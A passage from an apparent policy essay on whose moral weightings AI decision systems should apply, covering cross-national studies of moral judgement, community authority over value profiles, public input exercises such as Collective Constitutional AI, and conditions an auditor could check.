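The weights also need a floor, which they do not themselves provide. Suppose a drug would give 10 more years to someone who is permanently unable to walk. German weights count this as 7.76 QALYs and Indonesian weights as 3.87, while the same 10 years for someone in full health count as 10. A disabled patient could therefore lose out on life-saving treatment because other people rated life with a disability as worse than life in full health. In the Affordable Care Act (2010), the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for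 older and disabled people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers. NICE kept the QALY, but when it consulted on the new weights, it asked whether the change could lead to unlawful discrimination on grounds such as age, disability or religion.

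## How far communities' value weightings differ

A local profile is worth loading only if communities' typical weightings differ enough to change some decisions, and people within each community agree enough for one profile to represent them. The national value sets for health suggest that countries can differ widely on some illnesses. Researchers have looked for similar differences in moral judgement, using imaginary crashes, trolley cases, real money and chatbot answers.

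### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma has two outcomes, and the visitor chooses who lives. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the characters were human or animal, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low status, in the car or on the road, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them.

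For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The figure for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four.

The researchers then used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine scores. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women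 and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had a similarly weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a similarly moderate one for sparing people who were crossing legally.

These clusters show which countries resemble each other but reveal little about how far apart they are. The researchers standardised each factor before grouping the countries, so the typical gap between countries counted as one unit whether it was large or small in absolute terms. Some of the variation may also reflect people's circumstances rather than how they weigh values. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, and the researchers suggest that these visitors are used to seeing people break such rules.

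A shared floor might rule out other differences. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters (a correlation of 0.41). In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features, including age. Such a rule would remove the disagreements about sex, status and fitness, and also override most visitors' preference for sparing the young. Awad told Inside Science that experts don't have to follow the public's preferences, especially those the experts find problematic.

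The sample was self-selected. A map reproduced in PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* shows large parts of Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East with no participants. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population that would adopt driverless cars first. They have some evidence that the skew matters less than it might. Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, age, education, sex, income, politics and religion had only small effects on the nine preferences, and none reversed a preference. But the survey cannot show how people who never visit such websites would have chosen.

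Even with a perfect sample, 0.49 would not show how much weight individual visitors give to youth. It could arise if half the visitors always spared the young and the other half ignored age, or if everybody moderately favoured the young. A developer would want to treat these two populations differently, because a moderate weight on youth would represent only people in the second.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

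The same website offered three older dilemmas. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to all three from 70,000 people in ten languages, with at least 200 people per country.

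On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The level of support varied, most of all in Footbridge, where the average is so close to half that a modest national difference can change the majority view. Americans were much more willing to endorse the sacrifice than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the gap between East and West.

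This is some of the best evidence for the metric pluralist's view that communities share values but weigh them differently. People everywhere seem to mind more when a death is the means of saving others and when someone must use physical force, but people in some countries give these considerations more weight against the four extra lives saved. Still, if 60% of one country and 40% of another would push, a system that followed each country's majority would overrule 40% of people in both.

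The sample seems to have been even narrower than the Moral Machine's. Of the roughly 20,000 people who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. The researchers also found that people endorsed sacrifice more in countries where it is easy to form new relationships (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67). They suggest that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. They leave open whether this pressure changes what people believe or only what they are willing to say. If it changes only what people say, a profile built from the answers would partly reflect their caution rather than their values.

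### What a difference between averages hides

Suppose that people in two countries rate a value on some scale, that their answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, 0.15 standard deviations from each. About 44% of the higher country lies below that point and 44% of the lower country lies above it. The area the two curves share is the sum of these, or 88%. In general, with d for the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x:

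Overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

Chance that a random person from the higher country scores above one from the lower = Φ(d/√2)

For d = 0.3, the second formula gives 58%, not much better than a coin toss. If the countries have equal populations, nationality accounts for only about 2% of the total variance. A gap this small would still be highly statistically significant in large samples.

The hospital example shows what this means for a profile. Suppose individuals' preferred benefit weights average 0.55 in one community and 0.58 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both, and everyone gives autonomy a weight of 0.1. The averages are again 0.3 standard deviations apart. The autonomy floor excludes policy C, so people with a benefit weight above 0.5625 prefer policy A and the rest prefer B. The table gives the share of people in each community who would get the policy they prefer.

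| Policy chosen | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| A in both | 45% | 57% |
| B in both | 55% | 43% |
| B in the first, A in the second | 55% | 57% |

Local profiles suit more people than either uniform policy, but the gain is only 10 to 14 percentage points in one of the communities, and more than two in five people still get the policy they oppose. The case for local profiles strengthens quickly as the gap between the communities' averages grows. If the averages were a full standard deviation apart, at 0.5125 and 0.6125, local profiles would suit 69% of each community, while any single policy would suit 69% of one and 31% of the other.

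### Variation between and within countries

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculated this kind of overlap using World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They compared every pair of countries on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes. The average gap was 0.39 standard deviations and the average overlap was 84%. Groups defined by income, education, age or sex overlapped by 96 or 97%, and religious denominations by about 91%. So most people in a typical pair of countries give answers that are common in both, though answers differ more by country than by the other categories.

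A few gaps are far larger than the averages suggest. On personal and sexual morality, such as abortion and homosexuality, answers from Pakistan and the Netherlands overlapped by only 6%. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable such behaviour is, the Pakistani average was 1.6 and the Dutch average 6.7. On violence in the home, Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%, though the average Rwandan still thought it more wrong than right. A developer's separate profiles for Pakistan and the Netherlands would therefore reflect a real difference on some subjects and mostly noise on others.

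Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared value priorities in three large data sets, two of which covered more than 60 countries each, and found more consensus than disagreement. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity appeared to be shared within cultures but not between them. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"*, which surveyed 8,883 people online in 33 countries, almost all of them students, found the largest differences in religion, family roles, everyday norms and ethnic nationalism, rather than in the general values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study.

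People who share general values can still disagree about what to do, as we would expect if they weigh those values differently. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this. The study put questions from the European Social Survey to ten language models and measured how closely each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries agreed with each model. On the full set of questions, which includes practical controversies, a person's country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in agreement, at least about as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. On the 21 questions about basic values, country explained much less for most of the models.

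These percentages describe people's agreement with models, so they are only indirect evidence about how people's values vary. They do show that nationality is more than a stand-in for class or religion, because the differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to match the social make-up of the whole sample. But country and all 15 characteristics together still left between 57% and 72% of the variation unexplained, so a profile based on someone's nationality, religion, age and job would miss most of what distinguishes that person from others.

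The gaps also change over time. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tracked answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved apart on 27 of the questions, most of all on tolerance and individual freedom. The spread between national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first survey and the latest round, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Countries diverged on such questions mostly in the earlier rounds, after which the gaps levelled off, and neighbouring countries have become more alike. This favours regional profiles over national ones, and any profile would need regular revision.

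A developer's guess about a community's values may also be wrong. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that three leading models gave advice for Japan that was more collectivist than Japanese survey answers. Those answers were more individualist than Germany's, so the advice seems to reflect an old stereotype. For some countries, models need little adjustment. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that fitting a model to Britain, Canada or the United States takes only small, selective changes, and that the paper's attempts often changed the model's answers without bringing them much closer to the public's.

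### Fairness with real money

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied a trade-off much like the hospital's. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries each made a real decision, as an outsider, about whether to redistribute money between others (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). Their decisions affected somebody's earnings, which is an advantage over the crash dilemmas.

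In all parts of the world, the source of an inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of removing it, which is evidence that people widely prioritize fairness over efficiency. The countries differed mainly over whether inequality that results from luck is fair. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance and reject inequality that reflects luck. Libertarians accept both kinds, and egalitarians reject both. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, though the other two have substantial support in many countries. An earlier review, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), noted that meritocratic views are more common in richer countries and among richer people within a country.

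Libertarians and egalitarians disagree mainly about what fairness means, so a profile of weights would represent their disagreement badly. To serve both groups, a hospital would have to score equity differently for each.

A related trade-off is between one's own circle and strangers. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 64,000 people in 60 countries. They found that universalism, meaning altruism that extends beyond one's own circle, varies between societies and, among individuals, with age and religiosity. Someone's neighbours may therefore be a poor guide to how much that person would give up for a stranger.

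### What people want from a chatbot

Surveys of general values may not show what people want from an AI system. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured these preferences more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a plea for comfort after a loss, and picked the best of four answers. The answers ranged from religious or traditional to secular, and differed in whether they stressed self-expression or economic and physical security.

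In all five countries, the largest group preferred a balance, but on both dimensions a substantial share clearly preferred each side. A chatbot that gave every Indian a traditional answer and every French person a secular one would disappoint many people in both countries. The 21 language models the researchers tested varied far less than the people did, and the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

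The researchers also released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so other researchers can see how far people disagree about the same answers. People in any survey of this kind can choose only from the answers they are offered, and the dataset was designed to address this problem. When a model generated four answers to the same request, a traditional one was among them only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. A company that collected preferences in the ordinary way could conclude that nobody wants traditional answers because it had rarely offered them.

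Most of these requests involved no serious moral conflict, so they show which values people like to hear expressed but reveal little about what people would sacrifice for them. Attitudes also depend on what the AI is used for. According to *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025), countries can differ dramatically over military AI, and marginalised communities sometimes trust medical AI more than researchers expected.

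Choosing to join the same community does not seem to guarantee that people think alike, though such communities are smaller than nations and might be expected to agree more. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) estimated the spread of opinion in 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit from the votes that comments received. On a measure where 0 is unanimity and 2 is an even split between four comments, the average was 1.54. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the study deliberately used contrasting comments and users can vote for several at once.

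### From an answer to a considered weighting

Comparing countries assumes that a question measures the same thing in each of them. The trolley researchers had their descriptions translated and then translated back, which catches errors of wording but does not ensure that people understand a concept or use a scale in the same way. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning by Alemán and Woods that the World Values Survey's main value scales do not allow meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The survey is therefore least reliable in measuring the large gaps between Western countries and the rest. Other researchers have found that the basic-values questions in the European Social Survey are more comparable across countries.

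Most of these questions also ask for a verdict, and people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A person who says divorce is never justifiable may weigh family stability heavily, believe that divorce does lasting damage to children, or regard it as forbidden by God. Only the first reason could go into a profile as a weight. To tell the three apart, researchers would have to vary the consequences and see whether the verdict changes.

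The Moral Machine came closer to this than most surveys because it varied so many factors at once. But it presented every death as certain, and visitors could not choose a lottery or object that the car should ignore a person's status. After 13 dilemmas, it showed visitors how much each factor had seemed to matter in their choices and let them correct this summary to say how much they thought each factor mattered. Awad and colleagues did not analyse the corrections, which might have shown how many people rejected the weighting their choices implied.

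None of these studies had people discuss a trade-off with others and then answer again, so they cannot show whether differences between communities would shrink after deliberation, as Yudkowsky partly hopes in his proposal, or persist, as Leibo and colleagues expect. Discussion within a single country might even widen the gap with others by leading people to apply their local traditions more consistently. A proper test would bring together people from several countries, give them the same information and measure their trade-offs before and after discussion. Until someone runs such a test, a developer who builds survey averages into an AI system is using answers people gave before discussing the question.

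## Who may set a community's weights

Even if a vendor surveyed people after such a discussion, they could not repeal the profile it built from their answers. A profile is a community's own if its members can change it through a procedure that the vendor has to respect. Profile 2 probably passes this test if an elected health board adopts it after a public debate. The requirements that the Chinese, Emirati and US governments already place on AI systems pass only to the extent that the people living under those requirements can change them. A profile set by majority vote is the community's own as a whole, but not every group's within it, since a group that loses every vote cannot change anything.

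### Who belongs to the electorate

A group cannot decide by vote who its voters are, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983.

Suppose a town with 1,000 voters has a hospital that also serves nearby villages with 500 voters. In the town, 600 people want policy A and 400 want policy B. In the villages, 100 want A and 400 want B. The town alone would choose A by 600 to 400, while the town and villages together would choose B by 800 to 700. A vote on whether to include the villagers wouldn't settle the matter, because if people vote for whichever boundary gets them their preferred policy, the town voting alone will keep the villagers out and the larger group will let them in.

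Political theorists have proposed two ways to decide who gets a say without putting that question to a vote. One is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. That would include the villagers, but Robert Goodin has argued that it would also include almost everyone else, since nearly anyone, in any country, might be affected by some option the voters could choose. The other is to include everyone the decision binds. This is easier to apply to an AI system with power over people, because a hospital, for example, can list the areas whose patients it may turn away. That would include the villagers but not distant taxpayers. This principle can't settle who gets a say over a chatbot, because a chatbot binds nobody.

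Either way, some official has to apply the principle, and people who are excluded need a way to challenge the decision, because members have little reason to do so for them. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez's children grew up on the pueblo but had no vote on the rule that excluded them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she could not challenge the rule in federal court.

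A developer can't avoid the problem by deferring to tradition, because governments have sometimes created the rules that are treated as traditional. *Rights of Exit* (Green 1998) discusses a Canadian case about similar membership rules. Some evidence suggested that the federal Indian Act, rather than indigenous custom, had excluded women who married outsiders, and that membership had once been much more fluid.

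### Minorities inside a community

Even if everyone affected has a vote, some members may have much more influence over the weights than others. *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998) argues that defenders of group rights overlook this because they treat a group's members as if they all had the same position in it and pay too little attention to home life. How a family divides its work helps determine who can take part in public decisions. Okin observed that male elites around the world defend violations of women's rights by saying "But this is our culture". The laws that religious and cultural minorities most want to control are often those on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, which affect women and girls more than men and boys.

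Suppose a family court wants an AI system to weigh family unity against a wife's independence the way her community does. If the court asks the community's recognised leaders, it may get an accurate account of their views but learn little about what the wives think. Asking every household might not help either, if one person answers for everyone in it.

The programme that governments agreed at the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing makes states responsible for protecting human rights whatever their cultural systems. Okin took it as a sign that thousands of activists from poorer countries wanted to end cultural excuses. The programme shows that people within these cultures contest such excuses, though activists are no more representative than elders. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, a reply to a related essay by Okin, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha argued that she had portrayed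 minority cultures as monolithic. If he is right, a developer who relied on her account could misrepresent women who defend their community's practices. A developer can avoid both mistakes by asking the women themselves, separately and in private.

Green argued in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) that minorities within minority groups, who are outnumbered both in the wider society and in their own group, have rights that their group must respect. International law sets a similar limit. UNSSC, the United Nations' staff college, cites the Human Rights Committee's position that nobody may exercise minority rights in a way that conflicts with the other rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. UNSSC adds that individuals have a right not to identify with a minority, which a hospital would violate if it chose a patient's profile by surname.

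### Whether freedom to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that people who dislike their community's rules mainly need the freedom to leave. *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) argues that individuals are free to associate, but that the groups they form have no rights of their own. A community may therefore live by rules that outsiders consider illiberal, as long as its members may leave and a wider society will take them in. Kukathas accepts that people can lose a lot by leaving, but denies that this makes them unfree to go. He also distrusts any authority strong enough to correct every community, since it could oppress them all. This is a serious worry about AI companies, because a few of them could end up correcting the values of communities all over the world.

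Green replies that a government cannot excuse mistreating its citizens by opening the border. Freedom to leave a group would therefore be enough only if leaving it were far less risky than leaving a country, and often it isn't. Green cites two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that owns its property in common, who sued for a share after their colony expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. Someone who expects to leave with no home, savings or family has little power to bargain over the rules. Green also notes that Kukathas would forbid groups to treat members in cruel, inhuman or degrading ways, and finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because the exception would be unnecessary if freedom to leave were enough.

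Leaving is easiest when the AI system is a consumer product. A user who dislikes a chatbot's values can switch to another one in a few minutes. But a defendant cannot leave a court because its software gives too little weight to liberty. An unconscious patient does not choose a hospital, and a conscious patient may live two hours from any other hospital. To leave a state's benefits system, a person would have to emigrate to a country willing to admit them. A court might also use a religious community's profile in a divorce at the husband's request, and the community's weights could then apply to the wife even if she left it.

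Software makes one kind of exit easier, because a patient could reject the community's profile without leaving the community. This works well for advice about the patient's own care, but not for rationing. If patients could pick a profile on arrival, those who stood to gain most from treatment would choose Profile 1, those from neglected groups would choose Profile 2, and the hospital would have promised more treatment than it could provide.

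People who cannot leave a community need some power to change its rules from inside, and stored profiles could make this harder. Green cites Denise Réaume's argument that most close-knit groups are somewhat vague about their standards, which leaves room for members to dissent. A profile that fixes the equity weight at 0.5 removes some of that room, because a member who reads the tradition differently now has to argue against a specific number. Green also distinguishes cultural security, which protects a group from unfair pressure to conform to the majority's practices, from cultural survival. A local profile can be justified as a way to give a community security against a foreign developer, but it is much harder to justify as a way to protect the community's present values from its own members.

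A state can help vulnerable members of a community by changing its own institutions, without intervening in the community or relying on those members to leave. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists see only intervention and leaving as options because they ignore the state's own part in making women and girls in minority groups vulnerable. For example, a woman may depend on a religious tribunal because the public courts are slow and expensive. Faster, cheaper courts would help her without forcing her to leave her community or closing the tribunal.

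### Settings for each user

A developer could avoid most of these problems by letting each user set the weights. Nobody would have to define the community, and dissenters could change their own settings. Individual settings would also fit people better than a local profile, since neighbours often disagree. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to customisation within fixed guardrails. For a decision that affects only the user, such as how much risk to accept for a longer life, individual settings seem clearly better than a community profile.

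Weights set by the user are much less suitable when the user's decision affects someone else. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people want from AI answers, included a request from an imaginary manager who considers women too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. If the manager could set the weight on equality to zero, the women who applied would be harmed. The same problem arises when a parent asks about a child's medical treatment or a landlord screens tenants.

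Individual settings also can't produce a shared policy, because the hospital would still have to combine all the residents' weights into one weighting.

Users also do not always choose their own settings. A husband who controls the family's account can choose his wife's settings, which is the kind of private power that Okin thought political theorists neglected. Many other people will never open the settings menu, so somebody still has to decide what the system does for them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* (2025) that a model's defaults are powerful.

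### Answers that give several views

A system could instead set out several reasonable views and let the person choose. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. This fits Ruth Chang's view that people should face hard choices themselves, and it shows users considerations their own community might never have raised. People often want it too. When Hitzig and colleagues asked participants what a good answer about universal basic income should contain, they favoured thorough arguments on both sides and disliked a one-sided stance.

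But when a system presents several views, someone has to decide which are reasonable enough to include, and communities can disagree about that as much as they disagree about weights. For the manager's question, participants wanted the model to challenge the stereotype that women are too emotional to lead and to warn about the law, rather than give a balanced discussion. Presenting both sides can also fail a person who needs help to decide, such as a frightened patient who asks a doctor's software what most people in the same position do.

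The method cannot settle a decision that must have one outcome. A hospital with one kidney must choose one patient, even if different views favor different patients. The hospital could show its board the arguments for A and B and let the board choose, which is a good way to set general policy. But if the system then makes thousands of decisions a day, it needs a weighting it can apply without asking the board each time. The case for a community profile is therefore strongest for decisions that bind several people, need a single result and come up too often for people to consider individually.

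### Attempts to ask the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to give the public a direct part in training a model. They worked at the Collective Intelligence Project and at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles.

The sample of 1,002 US adults matched the population in age, sex, income and region, but could not be matched by race because the survey company did not track it. It also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because trial runs with them gave poor data. This was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it left out people whom AI might still affect.

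Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own, using an online platform called Polis. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

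Group-aware consensus = P1 × P2

Each P is the estimated share of one group that agrees with the statement. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is "a kind of rule by the majority." That is only partly right. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Four in five participants support it, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. The smaller group can therefore block a statement, but it cannot get its own priorities adopted, because the larger group can block those too.

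The method also protects only the groups that the software finds. If 10% of each of two opinion groups strongly reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement goes in. Those dissenters might all be disabled people whom the principle would harm, but neither group's score would show this because they are spread across both groups.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and its model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused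 to answer.

But the participants never set any weights. They voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. If the public wants a chatbot to be honest and kind, the constitution does not determine what the chatbot should do when it can't be both.

In 2025, OpenAI asked a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each rank four possible answers to between 5 and 20 contentious requests. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the document, because the model had also learned from data on human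 preferences.

OpenAI's staff and software turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that models may write political content about any topic or politician for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to individuals, but the company refused because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share supported erotica for adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. The refusal may well have been right, since people who judge one answer at a time have no reason to think about how millions of such answers would affect an election. But it also shows that the participants were advisers. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them, and the immediate result was a revised document rather than a retrained model.

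The same participants rated what each answer should contain, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Hitzig and colleagues published these ratings in full, and a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to discuss patriarchal power. In the short version, the answer should have a neutral tone and mention gender equality. The researchers warn that the short versions often reflect the dominant views among participants, and their method gives no extra weight to women in polygynous marriages.

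In a follow-up test, scores from these criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons but predicted an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. A public's combined view is therefore a weaker guide to what any one member wants. Participants could also give every criterion a 10, and OpenAI accepts that they judged behaviour without having to weigh one principle against another. Both companies' exercises collected people's values but left someone else to decide how to weigh them.

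### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

Travis LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, rather than simply whether it is aligned. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The two groups share some members, but the worst failures are likely where they don't overlap.

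Predictive policing is LaCroix's main example. A police force wants to know where crime will happen, but its software learns from records of arrests, which depend on where officers have already patrolled. The software sends more officers to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Residents of these districts suffer most from the error and have the least power to correct it. Letting a city council set the weights would not solve this, because even good weights could be applied to misleading data.

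LaCroix's question, applied to the hospital, shows that a profile can belong to the community in one sense and still fail it. The board and the vendor may be satisfied with Profile 1 even though the patients who wait longest cannot find out that a weighting was involved. LaCroix also warns that adding more people to the decision can make the system's objective harder to specify. For example, people at a public meeting may agree on the word "equity" only because they each understand it differently, while a six-member board can say exactly what it means by the term.

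LaCroix goes too far in claiming that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, even in principle. LaCroix argues that anyone with a reliable measure of the gap between a system's formal objective and its true one could use it to write a better objective. But people can often recognise a bad decision without being able to write a formula for good ones. A hospital can review refused cases and count the refusals that almost everyone considers mistaken. This count is incomplete, but it can show that one group bears more of the errors than another.

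### A say over the categories

People who control the weights may still not control what the system measures. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls one result "ontological flattening". This happens when a system turns a contested idea, such as safety or inclusion, into a fixed category that the people affected cannot challenge.

In one of Mushkani's cases, 12 people rated locations on 20 streets for inclusivity, and a model trained on the ratings then assessed about 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging. A photograph does not show whether people feel accepted on a street, so the model could shift the meaning of inclusivity towards how a street looks. In another case, 30 community organisations helped reduce 634 ideas about public spaces to six criteria, which people then used to compare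 images. Many comparisons came out neutral, but the training method learned from which of two images people preferred, so it could make little use of results that meant "it depends".

The hospital's equity score has the same weakness. Suppose it measures how evenly treatment is spread across income groups and districts. A policy could then score 0.9 while disabled patients rarely received treatment, and even an equity weight of 1 would not help them. They would need the power to add disability to the score. A community that can change only the weights controls only the last step of the calculation, after someone else has decided what the scores measure.

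Mushkani's evidence comes from earlier urban-space projects by the same author and collaborators, and it does not show that giving communities this power leads to better decisions. But the hospital example does not depend on that evidence. Deciding where to stop is harder, since people can dispute any category and the hospital has to treat patients in the meantime. Mushkani recommends provisional decisions, with a public record of the reasons and of who disagreed, and a way to reopen them. Mushkani also separates consultation, in which people only speak, from stronger powers such as co-design, a veto, a right of appeal and a review that must finish before a decision can go ahead. By this standard, OpenAI's exercise was a consultation. Huang and colleagues gave participants more influence, because a numerical rule selected most of the content, but the researchers still chose the rule.

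### Conditions an auditor could check

An institution that claims to use a community's own weights should meet four conditions that an auditor could check: participation, protection of dissenters, contestability and revision.

To check participation, the auditor would compare the participants with the people the system makes decisions about, by age, sex, income, disability and place of residence. The institution should publish its draft profile and categories before the consultation, so that anyone can see what changed afterwards. If nothing changed, the institution should have to show which answers would have led to a change. Participants should also choose between actual policies, such as A and B, instead of only rating how important equity is.

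To protect dissenters, the institution must identify the people most likely to lose before it collects votes, instead of relying on software to find groups afterwards. It should interview them in private and publish their answers separately where this is safe. Giving each group a veto would make rationing impossible, because somebody loses under every policy. But if the people who would lose the most reject the profile, the institution should have to change it or give them a public reason that does not rely on a falsehood. It should let dissenters opt out of decisions that affect only themselves.

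Contestability first requires that patients can find out that a profile exists and which one the hospital used. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI forbids developers to present a model as neutral while it secretly promotes an agenda, and a hospital should meet at least that standard. A patient who objects needs an answer from a named person with the power to reverse the decision. The auditor can submit test complaints, time the replies and count how many complaints succeed. The hospital can also rerun the cases it refused under the other weightings it considered, to find the patients whose treatment depended on the choice of weighting. A person should review those cases first.

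A profile should expire on a fixed date unless the community renews it, and members should be able to force an earlier review, for example with a petition. The petition must be able to reopen the categories and the boundary of the electorate as well as the weights, and people outside the boundary must be able to sign it. Frequent changes would make it hard for patients and doctors to plan, so a term of several years is reasonable. But repealing a profile should not require a larger majority than adopting it did, because that would let the first voters bind later ones.

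## How one system can hold several weighting profiles

A profile that a community has properly adopted may still have no effect, because the software may load an old version or the model may not apply the weights. To check for this, the hospital's board has to know how the system gets from a request to a decision and how closely the model follows the weights it receives, which the profile alone doesn't show.

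### From request to answer

Suppose the hospital asks its system to choose among policies A, B and C. A system with several profiles would go through six steps:

1. It identifies the setting: which hospital is asking, what kind of decision this is and whom it will bind.
2. It selects a profile with a selection rule, such as "use the profile of the hospital that will give the treatment".
3. It checks that the body that adopted the profile had the authority to do so, that the version is current and that nobody has altered the file.
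4. It applies the floor and strikes out any option that falls below it.
5. It scores the remaining options and uses the profile's weights to pick one.
6. It records the decision, the profile and its version, the scores, the options the floor removed and the version of the model.

The hospital should supply the setting instead of leaving the system to guess it. The selection rule needs a way to handle cases that fit two profiles, and it needs a named default. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), which tested emergency triage, found that clinicians could not easily anticipate the priorities that models applied when nobody had stated any. A system that proceeds without a profile is therefore using a weighting that nobody chose and few people could predict.

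The system has to apply the autonomy floor before the weights. If it first picked C, Profile 1's winner, and only then checked it against the floor, it would reject C and be left without a decision.

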